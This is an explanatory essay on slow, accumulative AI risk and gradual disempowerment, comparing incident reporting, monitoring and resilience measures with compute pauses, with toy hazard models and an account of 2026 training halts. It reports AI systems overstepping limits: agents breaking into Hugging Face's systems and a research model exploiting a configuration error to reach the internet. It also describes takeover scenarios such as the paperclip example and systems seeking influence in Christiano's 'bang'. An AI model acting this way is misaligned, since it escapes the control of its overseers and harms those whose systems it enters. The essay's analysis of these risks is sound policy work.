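# Governance measures that become more valuable when AI risk builds up slowly

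## What is slow, diffuse AI risk?

Slow, diffuse AI risk is the danger that AI will damage a society through many small effects, over years and from many sources. Examples include a gradual loss of paid work, a decline in people's ability to tell real records from fabricated ones, and a steady transfer of decisions in companies and governments from people to software. The more familiar fear is that one extremely capable system will escape human control and quickly take power. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss both as existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Many slow, diffuse harms would be far less severe than that but would still matter.

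If the danger lies in one critical moment, the most useful measures are those that act at or before it, such as pausing the training of the most powerful models. Danger that builds up through ordinary use may have no such moment, so more depends on whether a society can repeatedly notice harm, trace its cause and change course.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Much of the vocabulary for this contrast comes from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Her decisive hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events that lead to extinction or unrecoverable decline. In the usual example, a thought experiment popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips acquires computers, factories and power grids so that it can make more paperclips, and removes the humans who might switch it off. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller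 disruptions build up and weaken a society's resilience (its capacity to withstand harm, recover and adapt) until a triggering event, which may itself be modest, causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, where greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor add up to a large total.

She identifies three differences between the hypotheses. First, the disturbance comes from a single superintelligence in the decisive case, and from many AI systems, each causing local trouble, in the accumulative case. Second, a superintelligence would affect practically every connected system at once, whereas ordinary AI systems affect particular clusters of institutions, and the effects spread along the links between those clusters. Third, a decisive catastrophe accelerates in one direction because every resource the system gains makes it harder to stop, whereas an accumulative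 catastrophe develops through interacting disruptions, each of which leaves society a little less able to correct the next.

The accumulative case takes its mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts behave together. A small disturbance spreads through a network, growing as each failure overloads the next component, until at some threshold the whole network tips into a different state. The failure of one power station can take down an electrical grid this way. Kasirzadeh does not try to locate this threshold for a society under pressure from AI, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. She calls for simulations to support it.

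For now, she offers a constructed scenario, the "perfect storm", set in 2040. It is a thought experiment with assumed figures, and she assigns it no probability. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use household devices as entry points, and democracies have adopted surveillance once associated with authoritarian states. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets already destabilised by AI-driven manipulation collapse, riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments busy with crises at home cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

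The scenario shows how harms in separate domains could compound, but it is less convincing as a demonstration that the gradual erosion causes the damage. Its trigger, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A simulation would have to estimate how much worse the preceding erosion makes it.

Other writers also distinguish between decisive and accumulative risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies this distinction to systemic risks. Its accumulative risks include the erosion of shared knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment and human enfeeblement. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies Kasirzadeh's hypothesis to employment. It argues that declining shared prosperity and impaired learning may look like short-term problems but can contribute to polarisation and instability that reinforce each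 other.

### Gradual disempowerment

A catastrophe of this kind might involve no collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a world in which the economy grows and governments function while people lose their influence over both. Large institutions now serve people imperfectly but tolerably. The paper attributes this partly to deliberate control, since people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, and partly to institutions' dependence on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and neither can neglect human needs entirely without damaging itself. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

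AI could remove this dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. An AI that matched people across nearly all cognitive work would leave them far fewer tasks to move to. In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending has made up about 70% in recent times, so people have bought most of what the economy produces with money they earned by working. If AI systems did the work instead, wages would disappear and most people would lose their say in what the economy produces.

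In discussing the state, Kulveit and colleagues draw an analogy with rentier states, whose governments rely on oil revenue or similar income. Such governments need less from their citizens and have less reason to listen to them. Taxes on AI profits could put other governments in the same position. Automating the police and the army would remove another check, since human soldiers can refuse orders and human officials can delay carrying them out.

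The cultural part of the argument is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can write, select and spread ideas among themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can influence each other against people's interests as easily as in their favor. The state can regulate the market and public opinion can restrain the state, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both policy and attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would relieve poverty, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state would no longer depend on their work or their taxes.

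This kind of risk can build up without any person or machine planning it. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. AI systems can be cheaper to copy than workers are to train, and they are not subject to the minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that apply to human labour. Meanwhile, people may well be getting richer. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so wage data from the early years would look reassuring.

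The weakest part of the argument is probably the assumption that AI becomes a substitute for people almost everywhere. If people can still do enough valuable work better or more cheaply than AI, institutions will still need them, and the argument loses much of its force. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for a permanent loss: people must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. A temporary setback for workers or voters, even one lasting a decade, would not qualify.

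Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes an earlier version of this worry. Machine learning is good at pursuing whatever people can measure over short periods, such as profit or reported crime, and less good at pursuing what they actually want, such as useful products or safe streets. This gap widens as automated systems make more of society's decisions. Companies learn to manipulate customers and police forces learn to suppress complaints, and there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano calls this ending with a "whimper". He also describes a "bang", in which AI systems that have come to seek influence for themselves stop cooperating during a war or disaster, and automated systems fail one after another.

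### Slow is one property and diffuse is another

Slow AI risk builds over years, which leaves time to observe and correct the harm. Diffuse risk has many sources and many victims, and no one actor accounts for most of the harm. A risk can be diffuse without being slow, as with Christiano's "bang", which has many sources but happens fast. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) considers a risk that is both slow and diffuse, in which repeated everyday conversations with AI systems might influence users over time. It presents this as an illustrative possibility and does not claim that every system has such an effect.

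| | Concentrated: one main source | Diffuse: many sources and victims |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A single superintelligence seizes factories and power grids, as in the paperclip example | Automated systems with many different owners fail together after a shock, as in Christiano's "bang" |
| **Slow** | One government automates its police and army over many years, until it no longer needs its citizens' cooperation | Daily conversations with chatbots shift the habits and beliefs of millions of people |

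The pace of a risk determines how long people have to respond, and how widely its causes are spread determines whether they can tell whose conduct to change. When a government slowly automates its army, everyone knows which government is responsible. With chatbots, people may have years to act but still be unable to identify a company whose product clearly caused the change. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk moves from one row of the table to another because a long erosion ends in a quick collapse. Observers used to the slow erosion could wrongly expect the whole process to be slow.

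Harm can build up slowly even when the technology improves quickly. A company can release a much better model in a day, but the model can't cause harm through jobs, courts or schools until employers, judges and teachers use it, and budgets, contracts, laws and habits slow adoption. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects the speed of adoption to vary because institutions differ. The European Union and China have binding rules for AI, while the United States has relied more on voluntary risk management. He argues from institutional history and gives no figures for adoption. The change may also come in stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If those teams win on efficiency while their human members defer to the assistants' values, important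 work could gradually stop serving what people want, even with humans still involved.

However, the pace of adoption is only a rough guide. Some effects arrive before the technology does. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and students may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over. And if capabilities advance fast enough, risk may not build up slowly at all. Christiano assumes that AI is widely used across society, which he considers less likely the faster AI progresses. If capabilities jumped abruptly enough, he would expect much the same problems to occur inside a single AI laboratory.

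### Objections

Civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity recovered each time. Kasirzadeh argues that an accumulation of AI harms could be different because the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, so a breakdown in one region can spread everywhere. She cites the spread of COVID-19 and its effects on economies and supply chains. But according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *existential catastrophe*, a collapse counts as existential only if it is both global and irreversible. Tight connections are a reason to expect a collapse to be global, but they give little reason to expect it to be irreversible, and economies and daily life largely recovered from the pandemic. Gradual disempowerment is a better reason to fear permanent harm, because people would lose their means of correcting it: votes that count, strikes that cause disruption,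 and taxes that governments depend on.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects on grounds of definition. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are merely bad in sum. On his view, an existential catastrophe must be the moment at which humanity failed. Accumulative risk could perhaps fit this definition if the trigger counts as that moment, although this would attribute to the last shock harm that many earlier ones helped cause. Gradual disempowerment fits much less well because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, permanent loss of influence can come about through gradual institutional change. Ord's own classification includes unrecoverable dystopia, which a society might plausibly enter gradually. A defender of Ord could answer that even a gradual decline has some last point at which recovery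 was possible, whether or not anyone noticed it. That may be true, but a point that people can identify only in hindsight is of little use to anyone deciding when to act.

Jedlička argues on sociological grounds that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. build their scenarios from feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow this down, above all organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and more recently American screenwriters went on strike for limits on AI. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and he still expects serious social conflict.

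One partial reply to Jedlička is that resistance depends on people noticing what they are losing. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise economic and political losses, but that culture shapes the preferences by which they would judge a cultural loss, so it may feel like a change of taste. The strong form of this claim is nearly impossible to test, but a weaker form, that some losses are harder to see than others, is plausible and suggests that Jedlička's counter-pressure will be uneven. It will probably be strongest where people lose jobs and weakest where they lose influence but stay comfortable.

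### Measures that suit harm of this kind

Institutions can deliberately supply some of that counter-pressure. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and emergency plans. For accumulative risk, she also recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's control over institutions, and funding research into how a whole society of people and machines could stay responsive to human wishes. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that limits on AI will mostly delay it, because anyone who follows them gives up money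 or power.

Five more specific kinds of measure become more valuable when harm builds up slowly:

- Incident reporting collects accounts of events in which AI systems caused harm, and in some schemes of near misses, so that other people can avoid repeating them.
- Monitoring of AI in use tracks what deployed systems do and how the people and organisations around them change, including changes that no single incident would reveal.
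- Adaptive regulation consists of rules with a built-in way to collect evidence and revise them in its light.
- Liability makes those responsible for harm pay for it, which gives them a reason to prevent it.
- Resilience measures help institutions to withstand harm that nobody prevented, recover from it and adapt.

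## Why does the worth of a safety measure depend on how quickly risk builds?

Most of the measures just listed work through feedback cycles, in which people observe harm, find its cause, change practice and check the result. Each cycle takes time. A compute pause, which halts or caps the largest training runs, does not depend on these cycles. It is the usual example of a pivotal-moment measure, which has to act at or before the critical point.

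Two small models illustrate how much the pace of a risk can change the ranking of these measures. Their inputs are assumed, because nobody has measured the hazard from AI or the share of it that one round of learning removes. The results are therefore not forecasts, but they are useful for their direction and for showing which assumptions they depend on.

### Model 1: the same hazard over two years or twenty

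A hazard rate is the current chance per year of a catastrophe, given that it has not already happened. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the total hazard, H. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how to pace AI development, uses the standard formula to convert H into a probability of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−H). This is a little lower than H because the catastrophe can happen only once.

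In Model 1 the total hazard is always 0.2, which gives an 18.1% chance of catastrophe. The hazard is 0.1 a year for two years in the fast case, and 0.01 a year for twenty years in the slow case.

Suppose a government creates an office to collect reports of AI harm and act on them. The office takes two years to set up and then runs two-year feedback cycles, each of which cuts the remaining hazard rate by 20% once it is complete. The first cut therefore comes at the end of year 4. In the slow case the hazard adds up as follows:

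| Years | Hazard rate per year | Hazard added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| 4–6 | 0.0080 | 0.0160 |
| 6–8 | 0.0064 | 0.0128 |
| 8–10 | 0.0051 | 0.0102 |
| 10–12 | 0.0041 | 0.0082 |
| 12–14 | 0.0033 | 0.0066 |
| 14–16 | 0.0026 | 0.0052 |
| 16–18 | 0.0021 | 0.0042 |
| 18–20 | 0.0017 | 0.0034 |
| Total | | 0.1066 |

A total of 0.1066 gives a 10.1% chance of catastrophe, so the office lowers the chance by 8.0 percentage points. In the fast case the office doesn't lower it at all, because the dangerous period ends before the office completes one cycle.

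Suppose the government instead imposes a one-year halt, which removes all hazard while it lasts and changes nothing afterwards. In the fast case, the halt removes half the total hazard and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 9.5%, a drop of 8.6 percentage points. In the slow case, it removes a twentieth of the hazard and lowers the chance to 17.3%, a drop of 0.8 points.

Someone who could choose only one of these measures would have to estimate the probability, p, of the slow case. The office has an expected gain of 8.0p points, and the halt has one of 0.8p + 8.6(1 − p) points. The two are equal when p is roughly 54%, and the office is the better choice when p is higher.

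That figure depends heavily on how much each cycle cuts the hazard rate. If the cut were 5% instead of 20%, the office would gain only 2.7 points over twenty years, and the break-even credence would rise to 82%. Making the office quicker helps little in the fast case. With six months of set-up and six-month cycles, it would be four times as quick but would still gain only 2.3 points over two years. Real institutions may well take longer than either version of the office.

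How the hazard is spread over time also matters. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a "mounting" extinction risk, which builds up gradually as the economy grows. If the hazard in the slow case started at zero and rose in a straight line to the same total of 0.2, the office would gain 11.1 points, because more of the danger would come after several rounds of learning.

The comparison so far has favored the halt by assuming that it removes the hazard permanently. If the halt only postpones the hazard by a year, the total is still 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is still 18.1%. The halt then does not lower the risk in either case, and the office is the better choice for anyone who gives the slow case any probability.

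| | Chance of catastrophe, fast case | Chance of catastrophe, slow case |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Office that learns | 18.1% | 10.1% |
| Halt that removes a year's hazard | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Halt that postpones the hazard | 18.1% | 18.1% |

A halt that only postpones the hazard can still be useful when combined with the office. Suppose the halt comes at the start of the slow case and the office can keep learning from existing systems while it lasts. Society then faces every later danger after an extra year of learning. In effect, the halt replaces a year at the initial rate of 0.01 with a year at about 0.0013, which adds 0.8 points to the office's 8.0. In the fast case, a one-year halt is too short to help, because the danger would end after three years and the office makes its first cut after four.

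### State risks and transition risks

Whether a halt removes risk or postpones it depends on where the risk comes from. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished risks that come from being in a certain state from risks that come from moving to a new one. He called the second kind "step risks", and Ord calls them transition risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk. Unless someone deflects it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because it has had another year to do so. A transition risk begins when the transition does, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

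By itself, a halt before a dangerous transition only postpones the hazard, because the transition is still to come. A halt removes hazard permanently if the dangerous period ends on the same date with or without the halt, as it could if a defence were due to be ready in two years regardless of what AI companies did.

This distinction has often been used to argue for delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes that each extra year of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, might reduce existential risk from AI by about 1%. It puts the yearly state risk at 0.003%, which is about 300 times smaller. If state risk were the only other existential risk, humanity could wait 1,000 years for superintelligence without much danger building up. But the essay adds that transitions to other new technologies could together be as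 dangerous as AI, and that superintelligence might help with those. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also thought the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the transition risk from AI.

These comparisons become less reassuring once AI systems themselves contribute to state risk. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that the years before superintelligence may have unusually high state risk, for example because early AI makes engineered pandemics more likely before anyone has built defences. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) makes the more general economic argument that standing still is not safe if any risky technology already exists. Further development can reduce the total risk by producing technical solutions sooner, or by making a society rich enough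 to spend more on safety. An earlier abstract by Trammell and Aschenbrenner adds that faster development leaves less time at each level of technology.

Gan combines both kinds of risk in a model of an AI laboratory. Slowing down leaves the transition risk unchanged and adds months of state risk. Pausing stops the transition risk for the time being, but the laboratory's current model remains in use. The value of pausing for a month is then approximately:

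(share of later hazard that the month's research removes × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still for a month

In Gan's scenario, a month's pause at the start reduces hazard by about 0.117 (0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002). By month 15.9 of an 18-month development period, a pause no longer reduces hazard, because the current model has become dangerous to leave running and less hazard lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce. The inputs come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan presents them as a scenario and notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. The formula is more useful than the numbers because it shows that a pause is worth having when people learn quickly during it, much of the danger is still to come, and waiting is fairly safe.

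If researchers learn nothing during the pause, the first part of the formula is zero and the pause only adds exposure. Gan finds an exception when the laboratory's computing power keeps growing during the pause. The laboratory can then move faster and spend less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. In the scenario, a year's pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even though nobody learns anything. The same pause raises the chance if it begins after month 12.8. The benefit also assumes that moving twice as fast only doubles the transition hazard per month. If the hazard grows more steeply, the burst of progress after a pause could increase the chance of catastrophe, a worry known as compute overhang.

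EA Forum describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. That description suits a sudden takeover by a newly built system, but it fits accumulative risk less well, since much of the harm would come from living with AI systems for years after their release. Accumulative risk also differs from an ordinary state risk such as an asteroid strike, where a miss this year does not make next year's asteroid more dangerous. A court system or a press that AI weakens this year may be less able to cope with the next problem, an effect that Model 1 leaves out.

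### Model 2: damage that builds up

Model 2 is a minimal version of Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. In it, society starts with no damage. Each year, 10% of the existing damage heals and AI adds 10 new units. Above 80 units, an ordinary shock could cause collapse. The units are arbitrary, and the damage could be lost trust, lost skills or weakened institutions.

Damage reaches 41 in year 5 and 65 in year 10. It then rises more slowly, because there is more damage to heal, but it still crosses the line in year 16. Without intervention, it would level off at 100, where the 10% that heals each year equals the 10 units added.

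Suppose a government makes one large repair in year 10 that removes 30 units of damage. Damage falls from 65 to 35, then climbs again towards the same ceiling of 100. It crosses the line at 80 in year 22, six years later than it would have without the repair. Raising the healing rate from 10% to 13% lowers the ceiling itself to 10 ÷ 0.13, or 76.9, so damage never reaches 80, even though this looks like a much smaller change than the repair. Cutting the yearly damage to less than 8 units would also keep the total below 80.

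| Change | Year in which damage passes 80 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| One removal of 30 units in year 10 | 22 |
| Healing at 12% from the start | 26 |
| Healing at 13% from the start | Never |
| Healing at 13% from the start, but yearly damage grows by 2% a year | 15 |

A single repair fails here because the process that causes the damage continues. If the government removed 30 units every eight years, damage would stay below 80 indefinitely, but this would require a permanent institution to keep noticing the damage, paying for repairs and carrying them out.

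The success of 13% healing is fragile, though. At 12%, damage levels off at 83.3 and still crosses the line, only ten years later than otherwise. If the line were at 70 units instead of 80, healing at 13% would only delay the crossing from year 12 to year 18. Nobody knows where such a line lies for a society, or whether it is sharp. And if the yearly damage grows by just 2% a year, healing at 13% delays the crossing by only three years, from year 12 to year 15. This is a serious weakness if people use AI more each year, because the healing rate would then have to keep improving, which again depends on feedback cycles.

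The ranking also reverses when damage comes quickly. If a surge adds 50 units of damage a year for two years, damage reaches 95 with 10% healing and 93.5 with 13% healing. Removing 30 units after the first year, with healing still at 10%, keeps the peak at 68, below the line. So one large repair can save a society from a short surge, while a steady improvement in recovery barely helps.

### Would a slow danger attract the work anyway?

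Both models count the full benefit of a measure, as though nobody else would have taken it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a reason to doubt that assumption. They consider how long "takeoff" might last, meaning the time between the first AI of roughly human level and AI that far exceeds people in almost every area. A fast takeoff could last days, weeks or months, and a slow one years or decades. During a slow takeoff, researchers would know much better what kind of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. More importantly, society would see the danger approaching and might support safety work as strongly as it supports work on climate change. They suggest that the total could reach "perhaps hundreds of times" what people had done before.

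A small early contribution to safety research might hardly matter in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it could be a large share of all the work done. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that safety research today should generally focus on fast takeoffs, even though slow ones are more desirable and may be more likely.

The strength of this argument depends on how quickly extra work loses its value. Suppose each doubling of total work adds the same amount of safety. If a slow scenario attracts 100 times as much work as a fast one, an extra researcher achieves a hundredth as much in the slow one. If the stakes were the same, the slow scenario would then have to be 100 times as likely to deserve equal attention, so a 54% credence in it would be far too low.

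However, the total amount of work is not the only thing that counts. In Model 1 the office needs four years to make its first cut, and extra money later may not make up for a late start. Suppose that in the slow case other people would eventually create an identical office anyway. The benefit of creating it now is then only the benefit of the head start:

| When others would start the same office | Gain from starting now, slow case | Credence in the slow case at which it equals the halt |
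|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.0 points | 54% |
| 10 years later | 6.3 points | 61% |
| 4 years later | 2.9 points | 81% |
| 2 years later | 1.5 points | 93% |

These figures assume that the halt removes hazard permanently, which is the favourable case, and that nobody else would arrange it. They show that Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument is strong when society responds to a slow danger within a few years, because others would soon have done most of what early effort achieves. If the response takes a decade, most of the original gain remains.

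The response could take that long, or never come, if the harm is diffuse. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect more work in a slow takeoff because people would see the issue as imminent. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord made a similar prediction about international agreements on AI, saying that if progress is gradual, increasingly capable systems will make the threat visible. That is plausible for the danger of a powerful system escaping control. But people can pay close attention to AI and still overlook a particular harm from it. A million slightly worse decisions in hospitals, schools and offices may produce no event that anyone would call a warning, and people often adjust to gradual change. In that case, the top row of the table applies and the early office keeps its full value.

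Some work also can't be done later. If nobody records how well people perform a task before they start using AI for it, even a much larger research programme ten years later cannot collect that evidence.

In a rough research note on a closely related argument, Forethought compares early and late arrival of fully automated AI research. It accepts that longer timelines bring more money, knowledge and warning, and probably leave fewer excellent opportunities for any one group. It adds that early resources then have more time to grow, since experienced researchers can train others and new organisations can mature. Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if full automation is 2 to 10 years away, while efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as protecting public knowledge or preventing extreme concentrations of power, probably achieve most if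 it is more than 10 years away. Those other problems are much closer to accumulative risk, so the preference for fast scenarios probably shouldn't carry over to them unchanged.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord limit their argument to direct technical research. They say it is a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when choosing a broader strategy, because the strategy may affect how fast the takeoff is. Their example is AI modelled closely on the brain. Safety researchers had opposed this approach because such a system would be hard to understand and control. But a system that is hard to understand may also be less able to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely and might be a reason to prefer this approach.

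Model 1 is a simple example of this. Without a working office, the chance of catastrophe is 18.1% whether the danger is spread over two years or twenty. With the office in place, spreading it over twenty years instead of two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 8.0 percentage points. If slowing down also adds state risk, as it does in Gan's model, the reduction is smaller, and without the office the delay makes catastrophe more likely.

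## What can a pause or an alignment breakthrough do when there is no decisive moment?

Slowing AI down helps most when institutions use the extra time to learn. Pivotal-moment measures, by contrast, are meant to remove the danger directly. The best known are a compute pause, a decisive solution to the alignment problem, and a "pivotal act" in which one actor ends the danger for everyone. Each depends on an assumption about where the harm comes from.

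### What each measure assumes

A compute pause works only if governments know whom to stop and when. Finding the companies looks manageable, because few can afford to train the most capable models. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, 2026.

Choosing when to pause is harder. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz distinguishes the moment when people die from an earlier point of no return, after which humanity has no realistic way out. He thinks this point is probably at least partly a continuum, and he doesn't rule out that it passed when the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model anyone could download. If informed people can disagree about whether they have already passed the point of no return, a government will struggle to time a pause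 just before it.

A decisive alignment solution would make AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. It would end the danger if the danger came from disobedience, as in the paperclip example.

The idea of a pivotal act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default. He means an action large enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal system. His usual example is using an AI just capable and controllable enough to destroy the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He offers it to show the scale of action required, not as a plan. The idea depends on one actor getting far enough ahead to carry out the act, and on the danger being one that a single action can end.

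Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objects even to planning such an act. A laboratory that intends to disable its rivals by force gives them reasons to race, keep secrets and distrust it long before anyone acts. Critch would prefer many institutions to reduce the danger together by legitimate means. His objection is stronger when risk accumulates, because the winner could stop the slow erosion of institutions only by keeping its power over everyone else for as long as AI remained in use. Most people would then have lost their influence anyway.

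### Harm that continues after the measure has worked

If every company stopped training larger models tomorrow, employers could still replace junior staff with existing models, students could still use them to write essays, and officials could still pass on automated recommendations without reading them. Use would probably keep growing for years as more organisations learned what existing models can do. Similarly, a one-off repair failed in Model 2 because the process that caused the damage continued.

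However, a pause would limit how far the process could go. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on AI matching people at nearly all cognitive work, and a pause that began early enough would prevent companies from building such AI. A long pause is therefore also useful against accumulative risk if most of the expected harm comes from future models, but much less useful if today's models are enough to damage courts, schools and the press.

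The level of a cap matters as well. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Such limits might help prevent a takeover by a superintelligence. But any cap above human level permits AI that can do people's jobs, so people could still be disempowered economically.

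An alignment breakthrough would not rule out gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz points out that gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to be misaligned, to disobey or misunderstand instructions, to revolt, or to collude. Even when every system does what its owner wants, competition can push firms to drop human oversight, leaving people to make fewer decisions.

According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen resisted this argument partly because he expected AI systems to have human owners who control them. Mowshowitz replies that owners will often give up control because systems that act alone will outcompete those that don't. Cowen has a point, since an owner usually keeps the legal right to switch a system off. But owners have less control than it appears if using that right would do them too much harm. Even if owners kept control, workers and voters might lose their influence,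 which is the main subject of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Alignment would still remove one source of harm. In Christiano's "bang", automated systems stop cooperating during a crisis, whereas aligned systems would keep cooperating. Institutions would also recover more easily if the software they relied on did what they asked. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concedes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with current AI, "leaving the economic and social impacts".

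Managing accumulative risk also has no end point. Protecting institutions from the everyday use of AI looks more like keeping a water supply clean, which takes continual work, than like ending smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980. Even if researchers one day solved alignment, people would still need to monitor how aligned systems are used.

### What the halts of 2026 achieved

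Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced three voluntary halts, which give some evidence of what short pauses do.

OpenAI announced the first in August, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the top level of cyber risk in OpenAI's own safety rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

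The second halt came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out of its restricted environments, and they found several, including previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed these and resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

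Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, although it had no incident to respond to. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that during the delay Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and moved staff to security work. In early December the delay had weeks left, and Anthropic had promised to extend it if progress was too slow.

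| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Break-in at Hugging Face; possible top-level cyber risk from Astra | A research model reached the internet | No incident; a higher internal standard |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
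| Length | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| What continued or resumed | Smaller training runs and evaluations continued | Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on October 1 | Other research continued; pretraining due in January |

OpenAI's September halt was close to a complete feedback cycle. In 11 days, the company observed a failure, looked for its causes, repaired them and tested the result. It could move quickly because the problem was in computers it owned and its engineers could test a repair by attacking it. A hospital would need far longer to find out whether its doctors were losing diagnostic skill.

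Even this cycle was incomplete. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that in late October, three weeks after training resumed, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

Anthropic's delay is harder to assess. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The article accepts that there probably was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed it to investors in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic released two new models on November 9 and paused the general release of some newer ones.

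Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both claims can be true, because six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead even though its other research, and everyone else's, continues. METR has also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

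Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates what each would achieve if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
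| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

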